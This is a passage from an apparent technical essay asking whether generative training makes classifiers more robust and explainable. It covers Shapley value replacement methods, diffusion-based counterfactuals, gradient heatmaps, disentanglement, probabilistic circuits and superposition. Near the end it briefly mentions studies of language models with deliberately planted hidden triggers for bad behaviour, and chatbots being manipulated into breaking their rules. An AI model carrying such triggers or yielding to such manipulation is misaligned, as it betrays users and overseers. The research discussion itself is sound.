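Their explanation is convincing for Imagen, which works at 64 by 64 pixels, but it's less clear that it covers the other generators. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti 256 by 256, both larger than the 224 by 224 that ordinary classifiers typically use. Parti also isn't a diffusion model, so diffusion noise can't explain its score either. The blurring experiments show that a high shape bias doesn't require generative training, but generative training may still raise it, as it did in the JEMs.

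Shape bias is also a questionable measure. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a high score can mean either that a model represents shape well or that it ignores texture. Removing the texture from the background of the test images raised the scores of unchanged networks about as much as training on restyled images did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people often disagree about which texture the standard test images show. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape.

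### Why the studies disagree

Style was a particularly easy cue in the film reviews, because almost every word of a Shakespearean review shows it, while only a few words may express the opinion. If the style matches the opinion 90% of the time, it should shift the log-odds by 2.2 in total, however many words show it. A good language model would infer the style from the first few words and then assign high probability to more words in that style, so they would add little evidence. A weaker one might treat each word as independent evidence, as naive Bayes does. With 20 words and a shift of 0.5 for each, the style would contribute 10 and easily outweigh the opinion. This would explain why GPT-2 did so badly, though the experiments didn't test it.

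In Waterbirds, the bird nearly always indicates the correct label, while the background is sometimes misleading. This resembles the artificial data with a reliable core feature, on which LDA did well. But a classifier benefits only if it has learned what the birds look like, which depends on the quality of the density model. In CelebA, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the diffusion classifier became more accurate as its loss on unseen images fell. Larger generative models also did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but a larger one did worse on the new hospital's slides in Camelyon17, probably because it overfitted the limited training data.

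A model that ignores fine detail will avoid shortcuts based on fine texture, but it may still rely on coarse ones, such as water behind a bird, which is still visible after blurring. So the diffusion classifiers' success on Waterbirds probably isn't due to a preference for coarse features. In tasks where texture is the right cue, preferring coarse features can be harmful. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that in such tasks the coarse features can themselves be the shortcut.

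## Does explaining a prediction require a model of the inputs?

When a classifier labels a photograph "water bird", a user may want to know whether it relied on the bird or on the water behind it. One test is to replace the water and see whether the label changes, but the result depends on the replacement. A grey patch makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data, and a forest introduces another cue. A generative model could supply realistic replacements, which is the main reason to think that good explanations depend on generative learning.

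Someone could train the generative model separately, though, and use it to explain an ordinary discriminative classifier. So even if explanations require a model of the inputs, it doesn't follow that classifiers should be generative.

### Dividing the credit among features

Shapley values are a standard way to divide the credit for an output among the features. They come from game theory, where they split a team's earnings among its players. Imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets credit for the average change in the output when its turn comes:

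$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before feature $i$. The credits add up to the output for this input minus the average output.

Computing $v(S)$ requires values for the unknown features, and there are two common ways to choose them. Independent replacement copies them from a randomly chosen training example, whatever the known features are. Conditional replacement draws them from their distribution given the known features. With $f$ for the model, $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the others, the two versions are

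$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

Independent replacement needs only a collection of examples, but conditional replacement must account for how the features depend on each other, and $p(y|x)$ contains no information about that.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a tiny example to show how much the choice matters. Two binary features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

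| Known features | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, revealing the first feature always raises the output by 0.5 and revealing the second never changes it, so the credits are 0.5 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever feature is revealed earlier also determines the other's value, so revealing it raises the output by 0.5 and revealing the other adds nothing. Each feature is revealed earlier half the time, so each gets a credit of 0.25.

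### Which replacement is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement. A program's output depends on its inputs, so the effect of a feature is how the output changes when someone changes that input and leaves the others alone. Changing the second number in the example never affects the output, so any credit for it is misleading. In their view, conditional replacement confuses setting a feature to 1 with observing that it is 1, and only the observation is evidence about the other features.

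The creators of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, defined the values with conditional replacement but used independent replacement as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the values should have been defined with independent replacement.

They also compared the two methods on linear models. They took the correct credit for feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, and independent replacement came closer to this. But for a linear model, independent replacement gives exactly this formula, apart from sampling error, so the test assumes that independent replacement is correct.

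*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional replacement. Its main objection to independent replacement is that this method creates inputs that could never occur, such as a handwritten digit with some pixels copied from another. Such inputs are absent from the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless.

They tested this on artificial data with a known explanation. Each ordinary example had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the data, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier correctly, so a good explanation should give the most credit to those five features. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this when there was very little noise, and two-thirds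 failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer mistakes. Independent replacement mixes values from different examples, which breaks the agreement between features and turns ordinary examples into outliers.

Independent replacement can also hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its prediction when the recorded sex changed. The new network was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. The credit for sex fell to zero with independent replacement but stayed about the same with conditional replacement. A network can still rely on sex without using the recorded value by inferring it from other features, such as whether someone is listed as a "husband" or "wife".

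Independent replacement better shows what the program does with each number. For example, it can show which of two sensors would corrupt the output if it broke, as long as the model behaves sensibly on unusual inputs. Conditional replacement is better for showing what information the output carries. For a perfect classifier, the conditional $v(S)$ is $p(y|x_S)$, so the credits describe how well each feature predicts the label. Frye and colleagues checked this by training 1,024 classifiers, one for every combination of ten features, and found that the gains in accuracy from adding each feature matched the conditional credits.

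But this means conditional credits provide little information about how a model works. In the example with two equal features, the features would get the same credits whether the model returned the first or the second. Likewise, if men and women had different incomes, sex would get some credit even in a lender's model that used only income. A conditional credit for sex is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model has inferred anyone's sex.

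### Conditional averages without a generative model

Frye and colleagues computed conditional credits in two ways. One was generative. They trained a variational autoencoder to fill in the missing features and averaged the classifier's outputs over many completions. The other skipped the completions and trained a network $g$ to predict the classifier's output directly from the known features, by minimising

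$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x)-g(x_S)\big|^2$$

The best prediction under a squared error is the average, so $g(x_S)$ approaches the conditional $v(S)$. They compared the errors of the two methods with those of independent replacement:

| Data | Independent | Generative | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
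| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The errors can't reach zero, because the known features don't fully determine the output. For drug use, the lowest possible error is 0.0436, which the direct method almost achieved.

The direct method did best on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many runs of the classifier. This fits Vapnik's advice, since $g$ learns only the averages the explanation requires, not the whole distribution. However, users have to train a new $g$ for every classifier, while one generative model works for any classifier of the same data. So conditional explanations require information about how the features are related, but a generative model isn't the only way to get it, or the most accurate.

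*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) shows when such averages can be computed exactly. The computation is NP-hard even for logistic regression with naive Bayes as the model of the inputs, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Their solution pairs a probabilistic circuit, which builds a joint distribution from products and weighted averages, with a regression circuit, which predicts a number such as a price. Both circuits have to split the features into the same groups and subgroups. Wherever the probabilistic circuit multiplies two distributions, the two groups of features are independent, so the algorithm can work on each group separately. When the circuit takes a weighted average, the algorithm averages the results for the parts. It continues down to single features, for which the answer is trivial. Its running time grows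 at most with the product of the circuits' sizes.

A classifier must also convert its score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which makes the exact calculation NP-hard again. If the missing features make the score 0 or 6 with equal probability, the classifier's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.998, which average 0.75, but the average score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. Khosravi and colleagues therefore use an approximation for classifiers.

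They tested the method by hiding some features from the predictor. On four regression datasets, it generally made smaller errors than filling in averages, medians or the most probable values. The approximation for classifiers also beat these alternatives on two sets of small images.

Khosravi and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts the yearly health insurance costs of people in the United States. The average prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, but the averages for women and men differed by only $974. They take this small difference as a sign that the model isn't unfair. However, these are conditional averages, so they also reflect any differences between women and men in age, smoking and so on. Even if the two averages were equal, the model could predict different costs for a woman and a man whose records were otherwise the same.

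The circuits can also compute average predictions for groups that are too small to study directly. For female smokers with one child, the average prediction was $30,974 in the southeast and $27,250 in the southwest, although the data contained only four such people in the first region and three in the second. The calculation is exact for the distribution the circuit has learned, but seven people aren't enough to check whether that distribution is right.

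### The smallest change that alters the decision

A rejected loan applicant may be less interested in how the credit was divided than in what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this kind for automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. To find one, a computer looks for the input $x'$ that is closest to the original $x$ and gets the desired label $c$:

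$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that the classifier assigns } c \text{ to } x'$$

Someone has to choose the distance $d$. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that this is difficult because features have different scales. For example, it is not obvious how many pounds of income equal one more year in a job.

For images, this is almost the same search that an attacker carries out. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) calls counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and attributes the difference to what the changes mean to people. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) treats them as distinct. It argues that the same method can produce both, but that they differ in how they relate to the true label and in how strictly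 they must stay close to the original. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be a real member of its new class.

In one sense, an adversarial example is an accurate explanation, because if a faint pattern changes the network's answer from "cat" to "dog", the answer does depend on faint patterns. But a person can't learn anything from comparing two photographs that look identical. To be useful, a counterfactual also has to be a realistic member of the new class, and a model of the inputs can help judge whether it is.

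For tables of data, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, used an autoencoder to find counterfactuals that are likely to occur. For images, researchers now mostly use diffusion models. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x|y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y|x)$$

The diffusion model provides the first term on the right, which makes the image more realistic, and the classifier provides the second, which moves it towards the new label. A typical method works like this:

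1. Add noise to the photograph until the details disappear but the overall layout is still there.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove a little of the noise.
3. Shift the image so that the classifier becomes more confident in the new label, while also pulling it back towards the original photograph.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced an early version called DiME. On photographs of celebrities, DiME changed a classifier's answer about whether the person was smiling in 97.6% of cases, and about whether the person was young in 98.9%. An earlier generative method, DiVE, changed the smiling answer in only 44.6% of cases until the researchers ran it for longer. DiME's images were also much more realistic as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, a standard comparison of the statistics of generated and real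 images. Its distance was about a tenth of DiVE's for smiling and an eighth for age.

DiME is slow because it runs a second round of noise removal inside every step, to give the classifier a clean image. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the clean image in a single step and changes only the pixels that affect the classifier most, usually 5% or 10% of the image. This makes it more than 30 times as fast as its baseline. Another method, ACE, starts with an adversarial attack and, according to *FiRe* (2026), uses a diffusion model to turn the attack's changes into more meaningful ones.

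### When a realistic picture explains the wrong model

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) found in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that a diffusion model wasn't enough to explain the predictions of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because the classifier's gradients still led to tiny changes like those of an adversarial attack. In one case, the classifier was 99% confident that a picture showed a weevil, although the picture had hardly changed from the original, which showed a ladybird.

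They solved this by adding a second, robust classifier from earlier work on adversarial training. Each step follows the robust classifier's gradient as closely as possible while staying within a fixed angle of the original classifier's gradient. The angle is less than 90°, so a small enough step still makes the original classifier more confident. In a user study, the resulting images had more meaningful features than those of two earlier methods.

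Researchers had to do something similar for retinal scans in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023). When they used an ordinary classifier's gradients to add signs of diabetic eye disease to healthy scans, the lesions were hardly noticeable. With a robust classifier's gradients, the lesions looked more realistic. So in both studies, the explanations were meaningful partly because of a robust discriminative model.

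The second, robust classifier creates a serious problem, however, because the images may reflect what it has learned. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the method produced meaningful-looking changes even for a random classifier, which has learned nothing. This happens because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random gradient is nearly at right angles to the robust classifier's gradient. If the allowed angle is 30°, the method picks a direction 30° away from the random gradient, towards the robust one. A step of length 1 then moves the image by $\sin 30°=0.5$ in the robust classifier's direction. The diffusion model probably smooths away much of the random part.

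The diffusion model can have a similar effect by itself. In the retina study, it removed lesions from diseased scans even when only the ordinary classifier guided it. If a classifier relies on faint patterns, a method that allows only realistic changes may fail to show them, which would make the classifier look more sensible than it is. Shapley values involve the same trade-off, since realistic replacements make the explanation less specific to the model.

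### What do gradients explain?

Gradient explanations take less computation and don't require replacement values. The gradient of a class's logit shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the logit, and many tools display this gradient as a heatmap.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that someone can change these heatmaps at will, without changing any prediction, by adding the same function to every logit. For example, the classifier for the two bell curves could have the logits $-x$ for A and $x$ for B, or it could have logits that make the same predictions but also fit the density. At $x=8$, the gradient of B's logit is 1 in the first version and −7 in the second, so a small increase in $x$ raises the logit in the first and lowers it in the second.

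Gradients of the loss don't have this freedom, but they can also be misleading. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

The heatmaps of ordinary networks often do highlight the object in the picture, which is puzzling. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that the logits of these networks happen to resemble a density model. If one reads the logits as a joint distribution, as in a JEM, the gradient of a logit is $\nabla_x\log p(x|y)$, the direction that makes the image more typical of the class.

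To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without an extra term called score matching. For the logit $f_y$ of the correct class, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f_y(x)}{\partial x_i^2}+\tfrac12\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\|^2\Big]$$

The first part encourages the density to peak at the training images, and the second keeps the gradients there small. Together they push the gradients of the logits towards those of the true log-density. The researchers also trained one network with the first part reversed, to worsen its density model, and another with only a penalty on large gradients.

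They then changed random images step by step to raise the logit of a class, and measured how often an independent classifier recognised the class in the result:

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Worse density model | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.6% | 80.1% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but the heatmaps followed a similar pattern. The two networks at the bottom of the table had the clearest heatmaps, and the network with the worse density model had the noisiest.

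To compare the heatmaps numerically, the researchers blanked out the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured how far accuracy fell. They tested all the rankings on the same ordinary network, so that a network's own robustness couldn't affect its score. The rankings from score matching and from the gradient penalty preserved more accuracy than the ordinary network's own. It would be odd for another network's gradients to explain a network's decisions better than its own do, so they probably show where the object is in the picture more than how the ordinary network makes its decision.

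The experiment supports a link between readable gradients and density models, but not the idea that training must include a density objective. The gradient penalty alone worked at least as well as score matching, which also includes such a penalty and may owe much of its benefit to it. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding explanations based on the gradients of logits where possible.

### Readable gradients from robust training

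Adversarial training often makes gradients readable too. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes a reason. It describes realistic images as forming a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A few kinds of small change, such as a slight turn of the head, keep an image on the sheet, while most random noise moves it off.

If the noise $u$ is small, it changes the output by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. Write $u_{\text{off}}$ for the part of the noise that leaves the sheet, and $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ for the part of the gradient that points away from it. Then

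$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\approx\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

A network is therefore insensitive to noise that moves a picture off the sheet if and only if the network's gradient lies along the sheet. Such a gradient describes a realistic change to the picture, so it should make sense to a person.

They also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, the gradient is zero in the background. The best classifier therefore doesn't have to model the background, whereas a full generative model does. This counts against the view that readable gradients require a complete model of the inputs.

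They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods for improving robustness, each at many strengths, and compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model. All the methods gave similar results. With little robustness training, the networks were accurate but sensitive to noise off the sheet, and their gradients were hard to read. With a moderate amount, they were still accurate but largely insensitive to this noise, and their gradients were most like the diffusion model's. With too much, they began to lose sensitivity to realistic changes as well, and both their accuracy and the similarity of their gradients to the diffusion model's fell.

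In another test, they added the letter "A" to images of digits as a distraction. Compared with an ordinary network, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter relative to noise on the digit.

In the main comparison, the researchers judged the gradients with an automatic measure of visual similarity rather than human ratings, and they used a diffusion model as a stand-in for the best possible classifier. They say they can't rigorously explain why robust training leads to insensitivity off the sheet. Their theory is also limited because, if every part of an image carries information about the label, even the best classifier's gradient will highlight everything.

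Still, these networks were discriminative, so readable gradients clearly don't require a generative training goal. One could reply that robust training leads a network to model the density implicitly, which is how Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the success of the gradient penalty. Explanations would then still be linked to a model of the inputs, but discriminative training could provide that model.

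### Explanations built into a generative classifier

A generative classifier can produce an explanation from the same numbers that it uses to choose a label, as the invertible network did with its heatmaps. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, do this with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. The model represents an image as 680 tokens, arranged in grids from coarse to fine, and predicts each grid from the label and the coarser grids before it. Each token $r$ gets the credit

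$$\log\frac{p(r\,|\,\text{coarser grids},\,y)}{p(r\,|\,\text{coarser grids})}$$

A positive credit means the label makes the token more likely. Within a single joint distribution, the credits for all the tokens add up to $\log p(x|y)-\log p(x)$, which by Bayes' rule is also $\log p(y|x)-\log p(y)$. If the image raises a label's probability from 1% to 90%, the credits add up to $\ln 90\approx 4.5$. In practice, the sum is exact only if the network's predictions without a label are consistent with its predictions for each label, which training doesn't guarantee.

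Subtracting one label's credits from another's shows why the model ranked one above the other. For a photograph of a little blue heron, for example, the researchers could map the regions that favoured "little blue heron" over "goose".

They compared their method with SHAP and with LIME, a tool that explains any classifier by fitting a simpler model to its outputs for altered versions of the input. One test added the tokens in order of credit and measured how quickly the model became confident in the right label, so higher scores are better. The other removed them in the same order, so lower scores are better. The researchers ran both tests before and after fine-tuning the model to give images a higher likelihood under the correct label and a lower one under wrong labels:

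| Model and test | LIME | SHAP | Built-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, adding tokens | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Original, removing tokens | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| Fine-tuned, adding tokens | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| Fine-tuned, removing tokens | 0.614 | 0.746 | 0.605 |

For the original model, LIME was clearly better than the built-in explanation, although LIME does not use the model's probabilities for individual tokens. After fine-tuning, the built-in explanation was slightly ahead, but on the removal test this was only because both got worse and LIME got worse by more. The fine-tuning also taught the model to separate the right label from wrong ones, which is a discriminative goal. These results are therefore weak evidence that generative training leads to better explanations.

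The built-in explanation takes only two runs of the model per label. But on 100 classes from ImageNet, the classifier itself needed over a thousand times as much computation as a ResNet-50 and was less accurate (89.3% versus 91.9%).

The explanations may also be unstable. When the researchers added a little noise to the codes behind an image, the picture looked nearly identical, but 69% of its tokens changed and the likelihood shifted noticeably. They made the classifier more accurate by averaging the likelihood over several noisy copies, but the explanations assign credit to individual tokens. Two photographs that look identical to a person could therefore get quite different explanations.

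## Are generative models easier to understand inside?

A heatmap can show which parts of a photograph favoured "heron" over "goose" without revealing what the units inside the network do. Many researchers have hoped that generative training would make those units easier to read. A network that has to reproduce photographs of faces could represent them compactly by keeping track of the few things that differ between faces, such as pose, lighting and hair colour, whereas a classifier can drop whatever doesn't help with the label. If the generative network stored each of these as a separate number, a person could read off the pose or change the lighting by hand.

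### Why the inputs alone don't determine the factors

Researchers have often tested this hope on variational autoencoders. Like the deep Bayes classifier, these models are built on the assumption that each image is generated from a short code $z$. Training favors codes that allow accurate reconstruction of the image and whose entries look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Researchers call a code disentangled if changing one real factor, such as the size of an object, changes only one entry.

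Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from the inputs alone. For example, suppose an object's size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

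These two numbers are also independent and standard normal, and together they determine $z_1$ and $z_2$. A model with the code $(u_1,u_2)$ can therefore produce exactly the same images, equally often, as a model with the code $(z_1,z_2)$. But changing $u_1$ alone alters both size and brightness. Both models have the same $p(x)$, so even learning it perfectly from unlimited images wouldn't reveal which code is right.

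The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a density. There are always infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

so that every entry of the new code depends on every factor. If the factors aren't normally distributed, one can convert each to a normal one, rotate them as above, and convert them back.

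Models may still find the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't account for whatever structure real data may have, and that this structure could lead some models to the right code.

To test this, Locatello's team trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods at six strengths on seven sets of simple images with known factors, repeating each combination with 50 random seeds. They scored the codes with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variation in scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a run with a bad setting often outscored one with a good setting because of its seed.

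Users can't easily recognise the good runs, because the measures of disentanglement require knowing the true factors, and scores that don't, such as the reconstruction error, were not a reliable guide. The team also tried choosing the best setting on one dataset and using it on another. When they used the same measure on both, this did at least as well as a randomly chosen model only 59% of the time. They found no reliable sign that disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples, but they didn't test whether such codes are easier for people to understand.

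Researchers can recover the factors if they make extra assumptions. For example, independent component analysis can separate independent factors that are mixed linearly and don't follow bell curves. If two such factors are spread evenly over a square, a 45° rotation turns the square into a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which also allows nonlinear mixtures.

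For curved mixtures, Locatello and colleagues point to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), who used changes over time. Suppose size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 in some videos, and the other way round in the rest. Size and brightness are uncorrelated in both sets, but $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a covariance of 1.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second, so a researcher can rule out that code. Hyvärinen and colleagues later extended the approach to observed variables other than time. Groups of images known to share a factor and the effects of a learner's actions are two other promising sources of information.

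A class label can also be such a variable, if there are enough labels and they change the factors in different enough ways. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ could then determine factors that $p(x)$ alone does not. This is a reason to learn from inputs and labels together, but it also means readable factors can depend on labels, which generative training was supposed to make less important.

### Circuits with exact answers

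Another approach is to make the model understandable by design. Probabilistic circuits seem well suited to this, because they consist only of simple distributions, products and weighted averages.

Here is a tiny circuit for patients. It gives a weight of 0.3 to one group and 0.7 to another. In the first group, 90% have a fever and 80% a cough. In the second, the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each group, the symptoms are independent. The probability that a patient has both is

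$$0.3\times0.9\times0.8+0.7\times0.1\times0.2=0.216+0.014=0.23$$

The first group accounts for 94% of this, so a doctor can see where the answer comes from. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) explains that circuits with suitable constraints on their structure can compute many such answers exactly in polynomial time. *ExplainFuzz* (2026) uses circuits to generate inputs for testing software. It argues that the circuits' explicit structure makes them explainable, because a tester can trace how each fragment of an input contributes to the input's likelihood.

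But a person can trace a calculation without understanding it. A doctor might call the first group "flu", but the circuit contains only the weights. In a large circuit, many layers of weighted averages combine groups of groups. These groups were learned by fitting the data, so they may not match anything a doctor would recognise. The theorem about disentangled codes is about a different kind of model, but the problem is similar, since we can't work out what a hidden variable means just from how well the model fits the data.

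*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) gets around this by having people choose the variables. A neural network first recognises attributes $a_1,\dots,a_K$, such as an animal's stripes or hooves, and a circuit then uses them to predict the class:

$$p(y|x)=\sum_{a_1,\dots,a_K}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(a_k|x)\Big)\,p(y|a_1,\dots,a_K)$$

A user can ask which combination of attributes contributed most to a prediction, or whether correcting the attributes would have corrected a mistake. Finding the best combination is generally hard for circuits, so some explanations can be difficult to compute even when the model gives exact probabilities.

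The network that recognises the attributes is still opaque. If it predicts hooves from a patch of grass, the circuit's explanation will be clear but wrong. An attacker can also target this network. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* proves that an attack can't shift the class probabilities by more than it shifts the attribute probabilities. The circuit therefore doesn't amplify the damage, but the proof doesn't show that it reduces it.

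The more robust version works like an error-correcting code. Suppose any two classes differ in at least five of their typical attributes. If an attack changes two attributes of a typical combination, the result is still closer to the right class than to any other. For each class, the model therefore adds up the probability of every combination within two changes of the typical one. In tests, this version withstood attacks better than several other models that predict through attributes. However, the main test attacked only one attribute at a time, which is the kind of attack the method handles best.

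### Language models as a test of the claim

Large language models provide a test on a much bigger scale. They learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i|x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the three words of a short text have probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1, the whole text has a probability of 0.00005. The training loss sums $-\log p(x_i|x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ over the tokens, which equals $-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Next-token training is therefore generative learning in the statistical sense.

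Yet every step is also an ordinary classification task, with the earlier text as the input and the next token as the label. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has more than 128,000 possible labels at each step. So training with a cross-entropy loss on labels can produce a full generative model, if the labels together cover the whole input. An image classifier gets only one label per photograph, so the important difference may be how much the labels reveal about the input.

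Language models learn the distribution of their data, but that hasn't made them easy to understand. Anthropic introduces the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its interpretability research, by saying of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) used a new technique to uncover internal reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's output. People can also still manipulate language models with carefully crafted inputs.

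This test may be unfair, because developers usually train language models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training rewards good answers rather than an accurate model of text, so it could be what makes the models opaque or easy to manipulate.

Further training probably isn't the main cause of the opacity. The small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023 had learned only to predict text, and a rater who scored its neurons for interpretability gave the median neuron 0 out of 14. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that further training reuses what neurons learned in the original training. However, they studied models with deliberately planted faults, such as hidden triggers for bad behaviour, so the result may not apply fully to training for helpfulness.

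The objection is stronger when applied to manipulation. Manipulating a chatbot often means getting it to break rules it learned in later training, and a model that only continues text has no such rules. Text classifiers with known right answers are a fairer test, and generative training didn't consistently make them more resistant to damaged text. People also normally use only $p(\text{answer}|\text{prompt})$ and ignore $p(\text{prompt})$, so a chatbot may contain information about how strange a prompt is that doesn't affect its answers.

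Generative training clearly hasn't made language models easy to understand. It could have made them somewhat easier to understand than they would otherwise be, but there is no discriminative model of similar size, trained on the same text, to compare them with.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

Superposition could also explain both opacity and adversarial examples, without blaming the training goal. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. In superposition, it does so by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations and letting the directions overlap.

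If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, the network's activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. Reading feature $j$ along its own direction gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. For example, the directions of five features in two dimensions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only one feature is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the rest. This works as long as few features are active at once. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature have a strength of 1, its reading is 0.62, and 0.31 is left after the subtraction, so the network wrongly registers it as active.

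Superposition would make neurons hard to interpret because each one helps represent many features. It would also help attackers, who can combine features in ways that ordinary inputs don't. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, an attacker who changes each of those others by 0.1 changes the first feature's reading by 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this on small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to draw conclusions about real networks because there are other convincing explanations of adversarial examples.

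These toy networks are trained to reproduce their inputs, the task that was supposed to lead to a readable code. They don't learn a density, so they aren't full generative models, but they show that having to reproduce an input doesn't prevent superposition. It might even encourage superposition, since a network that must reproduce everything needs to store more features than one that only predicts a label.

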